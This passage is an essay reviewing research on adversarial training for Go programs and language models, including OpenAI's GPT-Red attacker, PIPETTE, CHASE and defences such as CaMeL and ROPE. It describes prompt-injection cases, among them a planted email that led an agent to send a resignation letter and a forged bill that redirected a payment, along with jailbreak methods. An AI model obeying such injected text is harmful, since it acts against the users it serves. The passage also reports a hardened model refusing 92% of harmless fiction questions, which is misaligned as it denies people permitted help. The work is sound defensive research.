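Sceptics can read the nine rounds as a failure of the method. V9 had trained against nine versions of one attack, yet all three attackers used to test it won most of their games with further versions of that attack at some superhuman level of search. The training had not exhausted even the one family of attacks it targeted, let alone others such as the gift attack. Adam Gleave, who led the research, told Scientific American that "these vulnerabilities will be difficult to eliminate" and that similar problems in chatbots were unlikely to be fixed soon if researchers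 could not fix them in Go.

Another reading of the same results is that the experiment partly succeeded but ended early. Some of what the victims learned carried over to attacks from outside the training loop. From V0 to V4, they became steadily better at resisting the cyclic attacker trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, though none of them had played that attacker. The improvement stopped after V4, but by the end the attacker rarely won, so there may have been little left to gain.

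The later rounds also gave the victims little to learn from. V6, V7 and V9 trained against A5, A6 and A8, the three attackers that had failed to beat the previous victim when it used even modest search. The victims used 300 visits per move in training. At that setting, V9 won about 97% of its games against A8 throughout training, so only about 3% of those games contained a losing mistake it could learn from. At 8 visits, its win rate rose from 49% to 74%. Tseng and colleagues doubted whether training against such weak attackers was useful. Without these three rounds, the experiment had perhaps six productive ones. The retraining was also brief, since all nine rounds together added only about 2% to V0's training steps.

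Because the attackers were weak, the experiment seems to be a poor test of whether the loop would eventually run out of attacks. A9 shows that a strong attack was available all along, and the attackers of the previous four rounds had not found it. The loop cannot train the victim to resist strong attacks that its attackers miss, however many rounds it runs.

But better attackers would not remove the sceptics' main objection. Even in the productive rounds, learning to beat one kind of ring helped too little against the next. More rounds would probably have made V9 harder to beat, but the results don't show how many it would have needed. They are strong evidence against the idea that a handful of rounds is enough, even in a game with fixed rules and a narrow set of legal moves.

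### Two proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues found that a Go program needs little computing power to learn to resist any one fixed attack. They used about 18 times as much computing power to find the attacks as to repair the program. They conclude that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, and they propose two ways to achieve this.

One approach is to find more varied attacks with less compute, so that the victim can train against many more of them. They mention latent adversarial training as a possible shortcut, in which the attack directly changes the values inside the victim's network. This avoids the long search for a sequence of moves that would cause the same failure. OpenAI has since pursued variety by training its attacker against many language models at once.

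The other approach is to make the victim learn more from each attack, so that a few examples protect it against a whole class of attacks. Tseng and colleagues say that existing methods for training Go programs do not generalise this way, and the researchers do not offer one that does.

A rough calculation shows how the two remedies fit together. Suppose there are N kinds of ring and each round of repair protects the victim against k of them, with no overlap. The loop then needs

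N / k rounds

With the earlier figure of 1,024 kinds of ring, nine rounds would deal with less than 1% of them if each repair covered only one kind. If each repair carried over to 50 kinds, about 21 rounds would cover them all. Finding attacks with less compute reduces the compute needed for each round, while better generalisation reduces the number of rounds. The real numbers are unknown, and some kinds of ring are surely harder to exploit than others, but the example suggests that reducing the compute per attack may not be enough on its own if each repair stays as narrow as it was in Go.

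Tseng and colleagues also suggest looking beyond adversarial training. Besides PSRO, they mention a defence that keeps changing while the attacker is still learning. All the attackers here could practise without limit against a frozen victim, and a victim that updated itself during those games would leave them no fixed network to train against. That could help a company whose program runs only on its own servers, where it can see the attacker practising. It would help KataGo much less, because anyone can download a network and train against it in private.

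## Whether varied attackers and more computing power close the gap

Optimists can say that the nine rounds of adversarial training in Go failed because the attackers were few, similar and often weak. Sceptics reply that a larger set of attackers still prepares the victim only for the exploits those attackers find. Researchers have tried populations of attackers, and OpenAI has trained one attacker with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a commercial model.

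### Populations of attackers in control and games

The easiest way to get more attackers is to train several at once from different random starts. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes an early version from *Robust Reinforcement Learning Using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky et al., 2020), in which a control agent trained against a population of attackers that disturbed the physics of its environment. The agent overfitted less to any one attacker, coped better with unfamiliar test conditions, and was less brittle than an agent trained under randomly varied physics. But the benefit levelled off at a fairly small number of attackers.

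Czempin and Gleave suggest two possible reasons. Attackers that can only make small changes to the physics may have few distinct strategies to discover. The attackers also shared a training budget, so each learned less as the population grew. Vinitsky and colleagues tested the finished victim against attackers from other training runs rather than training new ones against it.

Czempin and Gleave tried the idea in two-player games, training a victim against n opponents that had identical networks and rewards and differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents trained against a frozen victim, then the victim trained against all the frozen opponents, and the cycle repeated. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the victim, so the total was n + 1 times the victim's own training steps. After 25 million steps, Czempin and Gleave froze the victim and trained new attackers against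 it for up to 50 million.

In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a light beam. New attackers took the lead after fewer than 15 million steps on average against victims that had trained only by self-play, and needed almost twice as many against victims hardened with 80 opponents. The results were noisy, and each increase in the number of opponents helped less than the one before. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the hardened victims on average.

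Oddly, attackers' average scores against the self-play victims fell after about 20 million steps, so in the long run these victims looked more robust than the hardened ones. Czempin and Gleave suspect the scores fell because the attackers' training had become unstable. Some self-play victims were hard to beat and others easy, whereas the hardened ones were more alike.

In the second game, Simple Push, one of two landmarks is the target. Only one player knows which, and the victim has to work it out from that player's movements. Attackers at first found no exploit, so Czempin and Gleave added a channel for the players to send each other meaningless signals, and then the attacks worked. Two opponents were enough to protect the victim here, and 16 did no better. New attackers had to train for at least as many steps as the victim had, and even with twice as many they gained only a small advantage.

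Czempin and Gleave think the difference comes from how many strategies each game allows. Simple Push has a handful, so two opponents may already cover them, while Laser Tag leaves more room for variation. In Laser Tag, an 81-fold increase in training roughly doubled the attacker's work. If Czempin and Gleave are right, the number of opponents a victim needs to train against depends on how many distinct ways there are to attack it, which nobody knows for Go or for language.

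A victim can also fail because the training game fixed something that a real attacker can change. PATROL, a defence that uses game theory to balance resistance to attack against ordinary skill, assumes one victim facing one attacker. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested it in the computer game StarCraft II, on a map where the victim controls one soldier and must kill another. The attackers controlled neutral soldiers that never joined the fight but moved in ways that misled the victim.

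| Victim | Wins without an attack | Wins under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 4% |
| PATROL | 98% | 82% |
| PATROL, attackers retrained in a different number | 98% | 38% |

The last row changes both the attackers' training and their number, so it is unclear which change hurt the victim more. The victim still won far more often than the undefended one, which suggests that some of the protection carried over. But it lost more than half of that protection when the attackers were no longer limited to the one-against-one set-up.

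### Why trained attackers become alike

Adding attackers helps little if they all learn the same trick, and reinforcement learning tends to make them do so. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, it gets a high reward for repeating it and may get none for trying something else. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety mode collapse.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this harms the victim model. The study ran two published methods for training attackers to write prompt injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small open language models on 560 tasks. It then hardened the models on the successful injections and tested them with three kinds of attack that were not used in the hardening.

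On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the training tasks, compared with only 33% for RL-Hammer. PISmith also supplied far more training examples. Yet after the victims were hardened by reinforcement learning, the most damaging of three unseen attacks succeeded on 47.5% of the test tasks against the victim trained on PISmith's attacks, and on 27.5% against the victim trained on RL-Hammer's.

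Both methods already try to keep the attacks varied, but they measure variety in the text. An attacker can satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant material, while still diverting the victim in the same way. The victim may then train on thousands of examples that all exploit one weakness.

PIPETTE measures variety by strategy instead. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the victim, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of strategies. The attacker earns extra reward for a successful injection that fits the dictionary poorly. The dictionary grows as training continues, so a new strategy soon stops earning the extra reward.

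The table shows the success rate of the most damaging unseen attack after hardening on each set of injections. "Imitation" means training the victim to copy recorded correct behaviour.

| Victim and hardening method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
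| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

There were only 40 test tasks, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points and the smaller differences mean little. PIPETTE also collected the most injections, which could explain part of its lead. On Qwen3-4B, though, it collected only about 16% more than PISmith and the worst-case success rate was less than half as high, so variety of strategy is the more likely reason.

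### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI put the same concern at the centre of GPT-Red. It trained GPT-Red together with a collection of victims, which it calls defenders, and each round of training went roughly like this:

1. Pick a task, such as answering a question from search results, and one of the victims.
2. Pick a place where the attacker may write, such as one email or one web page, and a goal, such as getting the victim to leak private data.
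3. Let the attacker draft an attack, try it on the victim, look at the outcome and revise. These trials do not count towards either side's reward.
4. Check the final attack against the rules. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
5. Insert the attack and let the victim carry on with its task.
6. Reward the attacker if the victim does what the attacker wanted. Reward the victim if it resists and also finishes the original task.
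7. Update both networks.

The victim must finish the task, so it cannot become safe by refusing to work. The rules in step 4 limit the attacker to what an outsider could plausibly control, typically a single tool result or a few unprotected files. The attacker can query the victim a limited number of times. It sometimes sees everything the victim did in response, and often sees the probabilities the victim gave to its words.

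Much of the variety comes from the tasks. OpenAI took tasks that it already used to train its models and let the attacker edit one part of each. The resulting attacks covered web browsing, email, calendars, programming and arbitrary software tools, and some were hidden in images. OpenAI also added jailbreak tasks.

The rest of the variety comes from the victims. In early runs with a single victim, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many victims, each robust to different things, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker does better by probing each victim for its weakness. OpenAI checked this by training an attacker against nine frozen victims and then trying the attacks it had found for one victim on the other eight. Many of the attacks did not transfer well.

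Training the victims alongside the attacker also made its attacks more varied and more widely effective. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker got better at beating the victims it trained against but worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat itself. When both sides learned, the attacker's success rate rose with each new approach and dipped as the victim learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the victim, much as in the nine rounds of Go.

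A smaller experiment compared three attackers as training partners for a victim. The first was a frozen language model prompted to attack. The second was also frozen but could test and revise its attacks, and the third learned along with the victim. The victim trained against the third attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. This supports the optimists' claim that an attacker should keep adapting, but the tests did not include an attacker trained against the finished victim.

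GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning that OpenAI applies to a production model after initial training on text. OpenAI describes this training as the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest in 2025 where people tried to inject prompts into AI agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than the human contestants had. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to sharply cut the price of an item, to order an expensive product and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI cautions that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red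 does not.

### What GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections but held some material back to test whether the protection extended beyond what the model had trained on. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset in each area out of training and left out programming agents altogether.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
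|---|---|
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and programming tasks | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking the 2025 contest scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the same contest | Resisted all of them |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row is the best evidence that the training taught GPT-5.6 something general. The model had seen none of these attacks, and some came from a kind of work that its prompt-injection training had left out. In Go, by contrast, each repair did much less against the next variant. Still, a sizeable share of the hardest attacks in the first row worked. Some of those results may be grading errors, since OpenAI says none of its tests is free of noise or ambiguity.

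The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is the most dramatic figure, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to new attacks. The test attacks came from an attacker that specialised in one trick, which GPT-Red also uses, so GPT-5.6 had very probably trained on examples of it. GPT-5.1 had learned to prioritise its developer's instructions but had not trained against a strong automated attacker. The comparison shows a thorough repair of a known weakness, like the repairs to KataGo.

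The human attacks are also a fixed set. The contestants wrote them for older models and had no chance to adjust them to GPT-5.6.

### GPT-5.6 by the standard used in Go

Tseng and colleagues tested their final Go program by training an attacker against it. OpenAI does not report doing the same with the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks before the tests.

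Although GPT-Red was a known attacker, in the contest scenarios it could query GPT-5.6 and use the results to revise its attack. That makes the figure of less than 4% much more informative than a result from replaying stored attacks. The figure is also conservative in one respect, because OpenAI ran the test without the extra safeguards that surround the model in its products.

But known attackers in Go could also adapt by search, and repaired victims still beat them until researchers trained new versions of the attackers. GPT-Red can probably adapt more within one session than a Go attacker can within one game, since it writes code, compares variants and reasons about failures. Even so, a rate below 4% does not show what would happen if somebody resumed the attacker's training.

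Up to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models also remained vulnerable to newer attackers after training against older ones. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, but GPT-Red still found working attacks against all the earlier models in the GPT-5 series, including those trained against its predecessors.

GPT-Red's success rate in the contest scenarios fell steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. The fall up to GPT-5.5 is good evidence of progress, because none of those models had trained against GPT-Red, and GPT-Red had practised on GPT-5.5. The drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 is harder to interpret, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and GPT-Red had not practised on GPT-5.6. Both facts lower the success rate, so some of the improvement may disappear against an attacker trained on GPT-5.6.

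A new attacker would also have some idea of where to look for weaknesses, because OpenAI writes that GPT-Red has so far had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks.

### Smaller loops

Several academic groups have run such loops on a much smaller scale. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to rewrite harmful requests so that a small Llama model would answer them, then trained the Llama model to refuse the successful rewrites. The attacker got no examples of jailbreaks and had to discover its own. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the refusal and one for keeping the original intent, so it gained nothing by watering a request down until it was harmless.

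In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent attack a system and another repair it. The repairs accumulated in the system, while the language models' weights stayed unchanged. In one experiment the system was the code of a pharmacy web application with ten known security holes, and in another it was the rules of a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful requests. In *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) alternated between training an attacker and training a victim, both of which take images as well as text.

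| Loop | Rounds | Progress | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE | 3 | Average harm score 0.479 at the start, then 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 | Five published attack methods |
| RvB, web application | 5 | 80% of attacks stopped by round 3, 90% by round 5 | The loop's own attacker |
| RvB, guardrail | 4 | From 0% to 45% of attacks stopped | Four public sets of prompts |
| SecTOW | 3 | Attack success on one benchmark 67% at the start, then 5.2%, 4.3% and 3.0% | Public benchmarks |
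| PIPETTE | 1 | Attack success of 0% to 10% after hardening | Two search methods, up to 250 tries per task |

The harm score in the first row is 0 for a refusal and 1 for a harmful answer that is as specific and convincing as possible.

None of these projects trained a new attacker against the final victim. The closest substitutes are attacks that adapt by search. In PIPETTE's final test, a language model repeatedly rewrote each injection in response to the victim's behaviour. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the stronger of the two search methods succeeded on 92.5% of tasks before hardening and 10% after it. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, the rate fell from 70% to 5%. These are large improvements against an adaptive attack, but the model rewriting the injections had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have found more that worked.

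Gains shrank in three of the four loops that ran for several rounds. CHASE's first round cut the harm score by 0.207, the second by 0.110 and the third by 0.047. Markasserithodi and colleagues take this as a sign that the game is converging. The cuts shrank partly because a lower score leaves less to remove, but they also shrank as a share of the remaining score, from 43% to 40% to 29%.

The CHASE attacker's own results are less reassuring. It resumed training against the latest victim in each round, and its average harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then to 0.22. The published attacks continued to become less effective in the third round, while the attacker that could retrain did almost as well as in the second. The share of requests on which it got past the refusal rose from 51% to 76%, but the answers it obtained became vaguer and less convincing.

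RvB's guardrail shows an even wider gap between the two kinds of test. In the last round, it stopped only 45% of the attacks devised by the loop's own attacker, but it stopped 99% of one set of public prompts and all of another. The untrained guardrail had already stopped 96% of the first set, so that test could show little improvement. The loop did raise the average number of turns per successful attack from 1.5 to 11.

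Hardening made the victim in CHASE less useful. In the final test of ordinary usefulness, the victim trained for one round refused none of 100 everyday requests, but it refused 92% of harmless questions about violence in games, stories and similar safe settings. Fictional framing is common in jailbreaks, and the victim seems to have learned to refuse based on the framing rather than the intent. Its score on a general conversation test also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

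### Separating variety from scale

Variety has better experimental support than computing power because two of the smaller projects changed it while keeping most other things the same. Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated their hardening procedure with attacks from only one published method, PAIR, in which a language model rewrites a request after seeing each refusal. The table shows how far one round of hardening lowered the harm score, with ranges covering two sets of harmful requests.

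| Attack used in the test | Victim trained on PAIR's attacks | Victim trained on CHASE's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 72% to 87% | 20% to 28% |
| TAP (a branching search over rewrites) | 9% to 13% | 46% to 54% |
| AutoDAN (evolves prompts by mutation) | 13% to 26% | 51% to 75% |
| PAP (techniques of persuasion) | No gain to 8% | 49% to 54% |

Training a victim model on one attack method protected it well against that method but little against the others. Training on the attacks that CHASE's attacker discovered gave moderate protection against unseen methods, but the resulting victim was much weaker against PAIR than the one trained only on PAIR.

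Dai and colleagues tested the effect of less varied attacks. Their loop normally stops training the attacker when its attacks become too similar to one another. Without that check, attack success against the final victim rose from 3% to 37% on one benchmark and from 0.6% to 9% on another. The attacker still earned high rewards, but the victim learned little from its repetitive attacks.

The effect of scale is harder to judge because GPT-Red combined more computing power with more tasks, more victims and a more capable starting model, and OpenAI did not publish a full-size experiment that varied only the computing power. GPT-5.6 may also resist injections better than its predecessors for reasons unrelated to GPT-Red. The closest to a clean test of quantity is in Laser Tag, where Czempin and Gleave added opponents without deliberately making them different and found diminishing returns.

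Training at large scale produces a better attacker. On ten data-theft scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red kept finding new attacks that worked after GPT-5.5, which had the same tools but not this training, had stalled on the harder scenarios. A developer who trains against such an attacker will find and repair weaknesses that a smaller effort would miss. Enough weaknesses may still remain for the next attacker to succeed, and OpenAI's plans suggest that it does not expect them to run out soon. It hopes that each more robust model will help train a stronger attacker, which will in turn help harden the next model. That cycle works only as long as new attackers keep finding attacks that succeed.

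## The view that hardening raises the cost of attack without ending it

More rounds and more varied attackers have made victims harder to beat, but new attacks still succeed. People who hold the third view accept this and measure robustness by how much effort an attack takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the term "work factor" from computer security, where it means the computing effort needed to break a system. They argue that developers should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not necessarily impossible.

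A simple inequality shows what a developer can change. Suppose an exploit costs C to find, is worth V to the attacker for each day it works, and works for T days before the developer repairs it. The attack pays only if

V × T > C

Hardening the victim raises C, faster repairs reduce T, and limits on what the agent may do reduce V. An attacker who values a single success very highly will be hard to deter, however much the developer raises C.

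### The price of beating a Go program

The best-documented figures for the computing power an attack takes come from Go, because Tseng and colleagues estimated how much went into every program they used. They measured it in GPU-days, each equal to one V100 graphics processor running for a day. Their nine rounds of adversarial training ended with a victim program called V9.

| Victim | Victim's total GPU-days | Attacker | Attacker's total GPU-days | Attacker's share |
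|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (unrepaired) | 21,681 | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | December 2023 cyclic | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | May 2024 cyclic | 3,671 | 9% |
| V9 | 28,296 | Atari | 1,401 | 5% |
| V9 | 28,296 | A9 | 7,337 | 26% |

By these totals, attacks appear to take little compute. A hundred GPUs could have trained the atari attacker in two weeks. The totals don't directly compare the compute needed for attack and hardening, though, because the victims' totals include years of ordinary self-play, which KataGo needed to play well at all, and several attackers' totals include the training of earlier attackers.

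V9's total breaks down as follows:

21,681 (starting network) + 282 (retraining the victim) + 2,223 (original attacker) + 4,110 (attackers A1 to A8) = 28,296

The hardening therefore added about 6,600 GPU-days. A9's total includes the same 2,223 and 4,110 GPU-days, so most of its compute is also counted in the victim's total. A9's own last round of training used only 1,005 GPU-days. The atari attacker shares 164 GPU-days with the original attacker, and the stall attacker shares all 2,223.

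| Attacker | Total, as a share of the hardening | GPU-days without shared training | As a share of the hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A9 | 111% | 1,005 | 15% |
| Atari | 21% | 1,237 | 19% |
| Stall | 37% | 211 | 3% |

An outsider starting from nothing would need the full total of compute. Measured that way, A9 took slightly more compute than the hardening. It was the only one of the three that still worked well when V9 searched a lot. An outsider who already had the original attacker could have trained the stall attacker with 211 GPU-days. All these figures are upper limits, since a better training method might need less compute.

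The comparison for the May 2024 attacker depends even more on the choice of denominator. This attacker started from the May 2023 attacker and took 293 GPU-days of further training. That is 0.7% of KataGo's total, or 1.6% of the roughly 18,400 GPU-days KataGo had used since it began training on ring positions. But only a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's games started from those positions. If the share was 0.3%, those games took about 55 GPU-days, and the attacker's extra training used about five times as much compute as the repair.

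Determining whether hardening made attacks require more compute means comparing the same kind of attack before and after, which none of these ratios does. With V9 at 256 visits, the atari attacker was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the unhardened network. At 4,096 visits, however, the original attacker was almost certain to win after 2,223 GPU-days, whereas the atari attacker had almost no success after 1,401 and had stopped improving. For attackers starting afresh, then, hardening seems to have increased the compute needed only when the victim searched a lot.

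### Repair is cheaper than discovery

Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to retrain the victim and 5,114 to train attackers, 18 times as many. In the fourth round, they used 8 GPU-days for the victim and 1,195 for the attacker, about 150 times as many.

Finding new attacks seems to have taken more compute as the victim hardened. In the second round, 439 GPU-days produced an attacker that could take on a victim with 1,024 visits. The fourth round used 1,195 GPU-days and reached only 256 visits, and the fifth used 862 and reached only 32. The third view predicts this, but the trend is uneven. Tseng and colleagues think a better training schedule would have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round, and A9 reached 512 visits with 1,005 GPU-days.

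The 18-fold gap reflects how few resources it takes to defend against a known attack, but a defender has to know about the attack first, and in this loop the defender's resources also went into discovering the attacks. An attacker can stop after one discovery and repeat it with almost no further resources, as Kellin Pelrine showed by using several of the attacks by hand.

The gap helps a defender most when someone else finds the attack and reports it, as happened with KataGo in early 2024, and least when the finder does not disclose it.

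### What extra search buys

The owner of a Go program can also make it more robust during play by letting it search more before each move. The table shows how far each attacker's win rate fell, on average, each time the victim's search doubled.

| Attacker | Range of victim's visits | Fall per doubling, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | 512 to 4,096 | 29 |
| Atari | 512 to 4,096 | 26 |
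| December 2023 cyclic | 4,096 to 65,536 | 9.5 |
| May 2024 cyclic | 4,096 to 65,536 | 5 |
| A9 | 4,096 to 65,536 | 4 |
| Original cyclic, against the unrepaired network | 4,096 to 10,000,000 | 2 |

Extra search is an efficient defense against the first two attackers but an inefficient one against the others. Sixteen times as much search lowered A9's win rate by only 17 percentage points. The defender has to run that extra search on every move of every game, while the attacker's own search stays at 600 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that each hardened victim needed more search to overcome its strongest attacker than to overcome a copy of itself.

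Training an attacker also takes more computing power when the victim searches more, because the practice games take longer. The atari attacker needed slightly more than four times as much computing power to do as well against a victim using 1,024 visits as against one using 256. But an attacker can avoid this extra computation if its trick also works against victims that search more, as A9's did.

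### How the balance changes with model size

Researchers have attacked only a handful of Go programs, too few to show a trend. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the compute needed to attack and defend language models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their tests used classifiers that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The attacks add a short string of meaningless text, chosen by trial or optimisation, so that the classifier mislabels the input.

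Each round of hardening consisted of attacking the current model, adding 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and retraining the model on a mix of pooled and clean examples. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%.

They then worked out how much computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time on the spam task, after different amounts of hardening. The relation is roughly

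attack cost ∝ (defence cost)^s, with s below 1 at every model size

If s were 0.5, a defender who used four times the resources would only double the resources an attacker needs. Attacks keep getting harder, but each further increase in difficulty takes more resources from the defender. The exponent was even lower against a kind of attack the model had not been trained on.

Larger models narrowed the attacker's advantage, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require fewer resources than attack if the trend continues. Larger models were also more robust when the attack text moved from the end of the input to a point near the end. But no model of any size was robust when the text moved to the beginning, so the trend may apply only to attacks close to the ones used in training.

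*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the data for one family of these classifiers. The computing power needed to push attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computing power for hardening, which would be a smaller share of the total computing power used in training. Canale does not claim that this holds for today's leading models.

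An attacker who can choose between methods will use the one that takes the least effort, which may not be the one that hardening or a larger model makes harder. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation, in trillions of arithmetic operations per request, needed to jailbreak three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on half of a set of harmful requests.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
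|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string (needs the weights) | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Eight ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

The first attack came to require 20 times as much compute, but the templates, which required the least at every model size, came to require only 2.8 times as much. Part of that increase is because larger models take more compute to run. A modern GPU can perform 22.8 trillion operations in roughly a second, so the compute required remained trivial.

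The compute needed for an attack can also fall again as training continues. Tulu 3, an open model, went through three stages of training after its initial training on text. Template attacks took 52.4 trillion operations after the first stage, 40.9 trillion after the second and 25.7 trillion after the third. A developer who measured this after the first stage but released the model after the third would have overestimated the compute needed by about a factor of two.

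### The price in attempts

For someone attacking a commercial agent, the number of attempts may matter more than the amount of computation. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another that is doing a job, such as deciding whether to accept a paper or handling a session that contains a password. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and sees how each one failed, while the victim starts afresh every time.

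Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played both roles in 945 contests.

| Victim | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

With only one attempt per scenario, all three models would have appeared almost perfectly safe. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so the figures in the last column are not upper limits. Across all contests, attackers made roughly 120 to 130 attempts per success, a small obstacle for an automated attacker.

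Learning from failures mattered more than repetition. With the same 15 tries on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none. This suggests that letting the victim remember too could make attacks harder. In a separate test, victims that kept a record of earlier rounds lost 31% of contests, compared with 57% for victims that started afresh. The benefit disappears if the attacker can open a new session.

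### OpenAI's update cycle for Atlas

If discovery is expensive and repair cheap, a developer's best plan may be to find attacks first and repair them quickly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a plan for a browser agent that reads web pages, clicks and types on a user's behalf. The cycle works like this:

1. OpenAI trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections against the agent.
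2. The attacker tries out drafts in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revises them before settling on an attack.
3. When a new class of attack works, OpenAI retrains the agent, giving priority to the attacks that currently beat it.
4. OpenAI uses the records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model.
5. The new version goes out to all users, and the search continues against it.

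OpenAI can also imitate attacks it sees outsiders using and feed them into the cycle. In one exploit the attacker found, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

OpenAI counts on three advantages over outsiders: access to the model's weights, knowledge of its own defences, and a great deal of computing power. Its learned attacker also sees reasoning that the company hides from users. These advantages should let OpenAI find exploits with fewer resources than anyone else, which matters because finding them takes more resources than the rest of the loop.

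OpenAI does not expect the cycle to end. It writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. Its stated aim is to keep raising the cost of exploitation, but it gives no figures for that cost before or after an update. The closest thing to a measurement is GPT-Red's falling success rate against successive models, which doesn't show how much it costs to find a new attack.

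### Limits that hold when the agent is fooled

Some defences reduce V, the value of a successful attack, by limiting what a fooled agent can do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these with defences that try to recognise or resist prompt injections. The attacker is a language model that has six rounds to improve its injections. Its only feedback is how often each earlier injection worked, which it uses to guess why and write a new one.

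Filters did badly against adaptive attacks. PIGuard, which deletes sentences that look like injected instructions, stopped every standard injection against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that the attacker had rewritten to list the attacker's account as the updated payment destination. The bill looked ordinary and contained nothing that read as an instruction, so the filter let it through and the agent paid. Attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time with two rounds of rewriting and 30.8% with twelve, so the filter added very little to the effort an attack required.

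CaMeL, one of the defences in the test, separates planning from reading. One language model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside text but cannot take actions. Before each action, fixed rules check where its inputs came from. ROPE, another of the defences, blocks a sensitive action if a key value, such as an account number, comes from outside content rather than the user.

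Under a rule like ROPE's, the false bill fails however the attacker words it, because the account number still comes from the bill. Ma and colleagues conclude that rewording cannot defeat CaMeL or ROPE as long as the rules are correct. An attacker has to find a gap in the rules, and more practice at fooling the model does not help find one.

Just telling a model to consider where information comes from is much weaker. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling victim models to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in two scenarios that relied on forged authority but did not change in the one where the attacker tried to get a password.

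### What the limits cost

Such rules also block legitimate work. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill in a file, the account number comes from the file whether the bill is real or fraudulent, so a strict rule stops legitimate payments too. An exception for bills would let the fraudulent ones through again.

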